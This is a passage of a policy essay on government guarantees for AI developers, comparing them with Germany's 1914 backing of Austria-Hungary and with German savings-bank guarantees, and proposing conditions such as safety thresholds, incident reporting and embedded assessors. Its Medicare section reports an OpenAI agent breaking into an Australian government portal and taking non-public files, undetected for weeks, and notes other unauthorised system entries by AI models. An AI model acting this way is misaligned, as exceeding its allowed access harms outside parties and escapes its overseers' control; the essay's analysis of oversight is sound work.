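David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, tried to end that expectation by ruling out a federal bailout. According to Storyboard18, he argued that the country had several leading AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. Bethmann Hollweg could not say this about Austria-Hungary. A patron with several clients can let one fail, so it is well placed to set terms. The argument is weaker if several developers get into trouble at once, as they might after borrowing to build similar data centres based on similar forecasts.

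Altman suggested that the government could instead own a reserve of computing power and guarantee loans for American chip factories. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had also asked Washington to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centres. TBPN Digest (2025) says there is little difference between these ideas and a bailout, and OpenAI would have benefited from them. But neither the reserve nor the loan guarantees would make taxpayers responsible for OpenAI's own decisions, since the public would still own the computers if OpenAI failed and a chip factory can supply any developer.

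OpenAI eventually got a guarantee from the chipmaker Nvidia. In July 2026 the two were discussing $250 billion of support for a data centre project in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion (The Straits Times, *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre*, 2026; headline figure in Singapore dollars). OpenAI needed the guarantee because it was unprofitable and had no investment-grade credit rating, so the project's builder could borrow on better terms with Nvidia's backing (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, 2026).

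By August Nvidia had cut its offer to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) puts the guarantee at $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the site. Nvidia limited its exposure, set a condition and got something in return, none of which Berlin did in 1914. But Nvidia's reported terms protect its money and sales and don't address safety.

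The US government still has influence over the Ohio project because it controls the electricity. Gardizy and colleagues report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was helping to decide which company would get the electricity, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. Because several companies are competing for the same supply, the government could ask for a lot in exchange.

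### What German banks did without their guarantee

Banking offers better evidence on public guarantees than AI does. Germany's savings banks are local lenders with public owners, and for decades the state guaranteed their debts. A legal challenge ended those guarantees in 2001, with a transition period until 2005. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) used this change to test whether the guarantees had encouraged risky lending. They compared the savings banks before and after the change, and checked whether other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, changed in the same way. The data cover 1996 to 2006, according to a column on VoxEU.

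The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers, and the other banks did not. An earlier working-paper version, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, gives the size of the effects:

- The average borrower's Z-score rose by 7.5 per cent. The score is a measure of financial health, and a higher one means a lower risk of bankruptcy.
- The average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent.
- The remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, although they were safer.

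The comparison with other banks makes it unlikely that a change in the wider economy explains all this. The result was not obvious in advance. A guarantee gives creditors less reason to watch a bank, but it also works as a subsidy that makes the bank more valuable, so its owners have more to lose and may take fewer risks.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same banks. In that study, ending the guarantees raised the savings banks' borrowing costs, mainly because costs had risen at the larger regional banks in the same network. This made the savings banks less valuable, and they took more risk. The result suggests that withdrawing support can make a client more reckless if it leaves the client with little to lose. Gropp and colleagues' design seems persuasive, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the effect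 of guarantees as settled.

For AI, the German evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that developers with guaranteed debts will probably find it easier to finance risky projects. The percentages do not apply to AI. Savings banks made ordinary business loans, and a bad loan mainly hurt the bank. The worst harms from AI would fall on outsiders, and lenders have no reason to worry about those harms unless they threaten repayment. A lender might even prefer an early release with little testing, since the revenue would start sooner. So lending without a guarantee may make a developer more careful with money but not with its models.

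### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent had already tried and failed to get data from another health agency and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

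The known damage was small. The portal held statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that the agent had seen personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported possible breaches of three other government systems. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angriest about how long Australia had waited to hear about the hack.

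| Period in 2026 | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had yet to record the breach | up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | at least 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The news travelled from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Australian officials then needed several more days to confirm the problem and pass it up. But most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by at least 26 days. To bring it forward any further, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better.

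Nothing reported about the breach suggests that Washington had promised to protect OpenAI, and the agent would presumably have done the same without federal support. The case is still useful because the people who took the risk were in a different country from those who dealt with the results. OpenAI chose the task and the safeguards. Australia had no say in either, but its staff had to investigate and secure the portal, and its government set up a taskforce and a review. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had also reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident.

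Albanese said he would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. If the American government pressed Australia to drop such a case, OpenAI would have less reason to watch its agents abroad, and the company's mistake would become a dispute between two allies.

### What a government could ask for

A government could make its support depend on safety thresholds, agreeing in advance which capabilities call for stronger safeguards and pausing its help if the developer goes ahead without them. Someone then has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered this question in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models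 had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Developers should probably not be the only judges of their own thresholds, since even a well-informed outsider can read the same evidence differently.

Incident reporting would need a deadline, a named contact in each affected government, and records good enough for an incident to be discovered. The Medicare case suggests the records matter most.

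**Independent assessors** working inside an AI company can check what it reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

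OpenAI named its own assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, OpenAI approves them and decides on requests for more access, and they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the Medicare agent. Transluce accepts no payment, however, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

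In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees. He still welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, and he thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord.

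Both companies chose their assessors and agreed to the terms voluntarily. A government paying for part of a developer's expansion could demand more. It could receive the unredacted report itself, which would largely address the worry about helping competitors, and it could stop paying if the company refused access.

Sharing losses would keep the developer and its lenders careful. In an invented example, a developer wants to borrow 100 for one of two projects. The safer project returns 115. The riskier one is equally likely to return 170 or 40, an average of 105. Lenders know which project they are financing and charge no interest on a safe loan.

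Without a guarantee, lenders to the riskier project want 160 back if it succeeds, because they get only 40 if it fails. The developer then gains 5 on average from the riskier project and 15 from the safer one, so it chooses the safer one. With a full guarantee, lenders ask for 100 back on either project. The developer now gains 35 on average from the riskier project, so it chooses that one, and the government expects to lose 30. If the government covers only a share of the lenders' loss, the developer's average gain from the riskier project is 5 plus 30 times that share. The developer therefore prefers the safer project as long as the government covers less than a third of the loss.

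This does not protect outsiders, because the loan does not reflect their losses. To protect them, the government could also require the developer to carry insurance or pay the first part of any damages.

A government may find it hard to carry out a threat to withdraw support once a data centre is half built, because as guarantor it would then have to repay the lenders for an unfinished site. It is easier to release support in stages and check the conditions before each one.

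### The case for generous support

Private lenders consider whether they will be repaid and ignore most of the benefits to everyone else. If advanced AI leads to better medicines or a stronger defence, private investment in it may be too low. Friar said the American government saw AI as a strategic asset. On this view, a guarantee that saves a developer from failing could be worth the money if the alternative is letting China take a lead that the United States could not easily win back. Generous support might even help safety, since a company that is short of money may cut its testing first.

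These are reasonable arguments for spending public money, but most of them apply equally to support with conditions. Competition with China is a reason to increase the country's total capacity, which a government can do by funding power lines and chip factories without covering one company's mistakes. If every domestic developer has to meet the same terms, none falls behind the others by being careful.

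The best argument against conditions is that they cause delay. If AI would bring benefits of $500 billion a year and the conditions delayed them by six months, the delay would cost about $250 billion. The conditions would then be worthwhile only if they cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points. A cut of about 0.2 points would be enough to justify a two-week delay. Nobody knows the real figures, but slow approvals need much more justification than a duty to report break-ins, which would cause almost no delay.

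### A company is not Austria-Hungary

A government has legal powers over a company on its territory that Germany lacked over Austria-Hungary, where it could not pass laws, search the foreign ministry or prosecute Berchtold. The government can demand documents, require a licence or order a system shut down while continuing to support the company. It therefore has many options between full support and desertion that Bethmann Hollweg did not have on 30 July. A developer would also find it hard to change sides, because its data centres and most of its staff are in the country.

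This difference helps only if the government is willing to use its powers, and a guarantee may make it less willing. Once taxpayers guarantee a developer's debts, a large fine or a forced pause could cause a default that they would have to pay for. The law is also much less help to other countries, as Australia found.

Vienna asked for German support to start a war, whereas OpenAI's researchers wanted figures on medical spending. With a developer, carelessness is probably a bigger danger than aggression. Berlin could have learned a lot by asking Vienna what it intended to do. Asking OpenAI the same question in June would have revealed nothing about the Medicare portal, because the company did not know what its agent would do.
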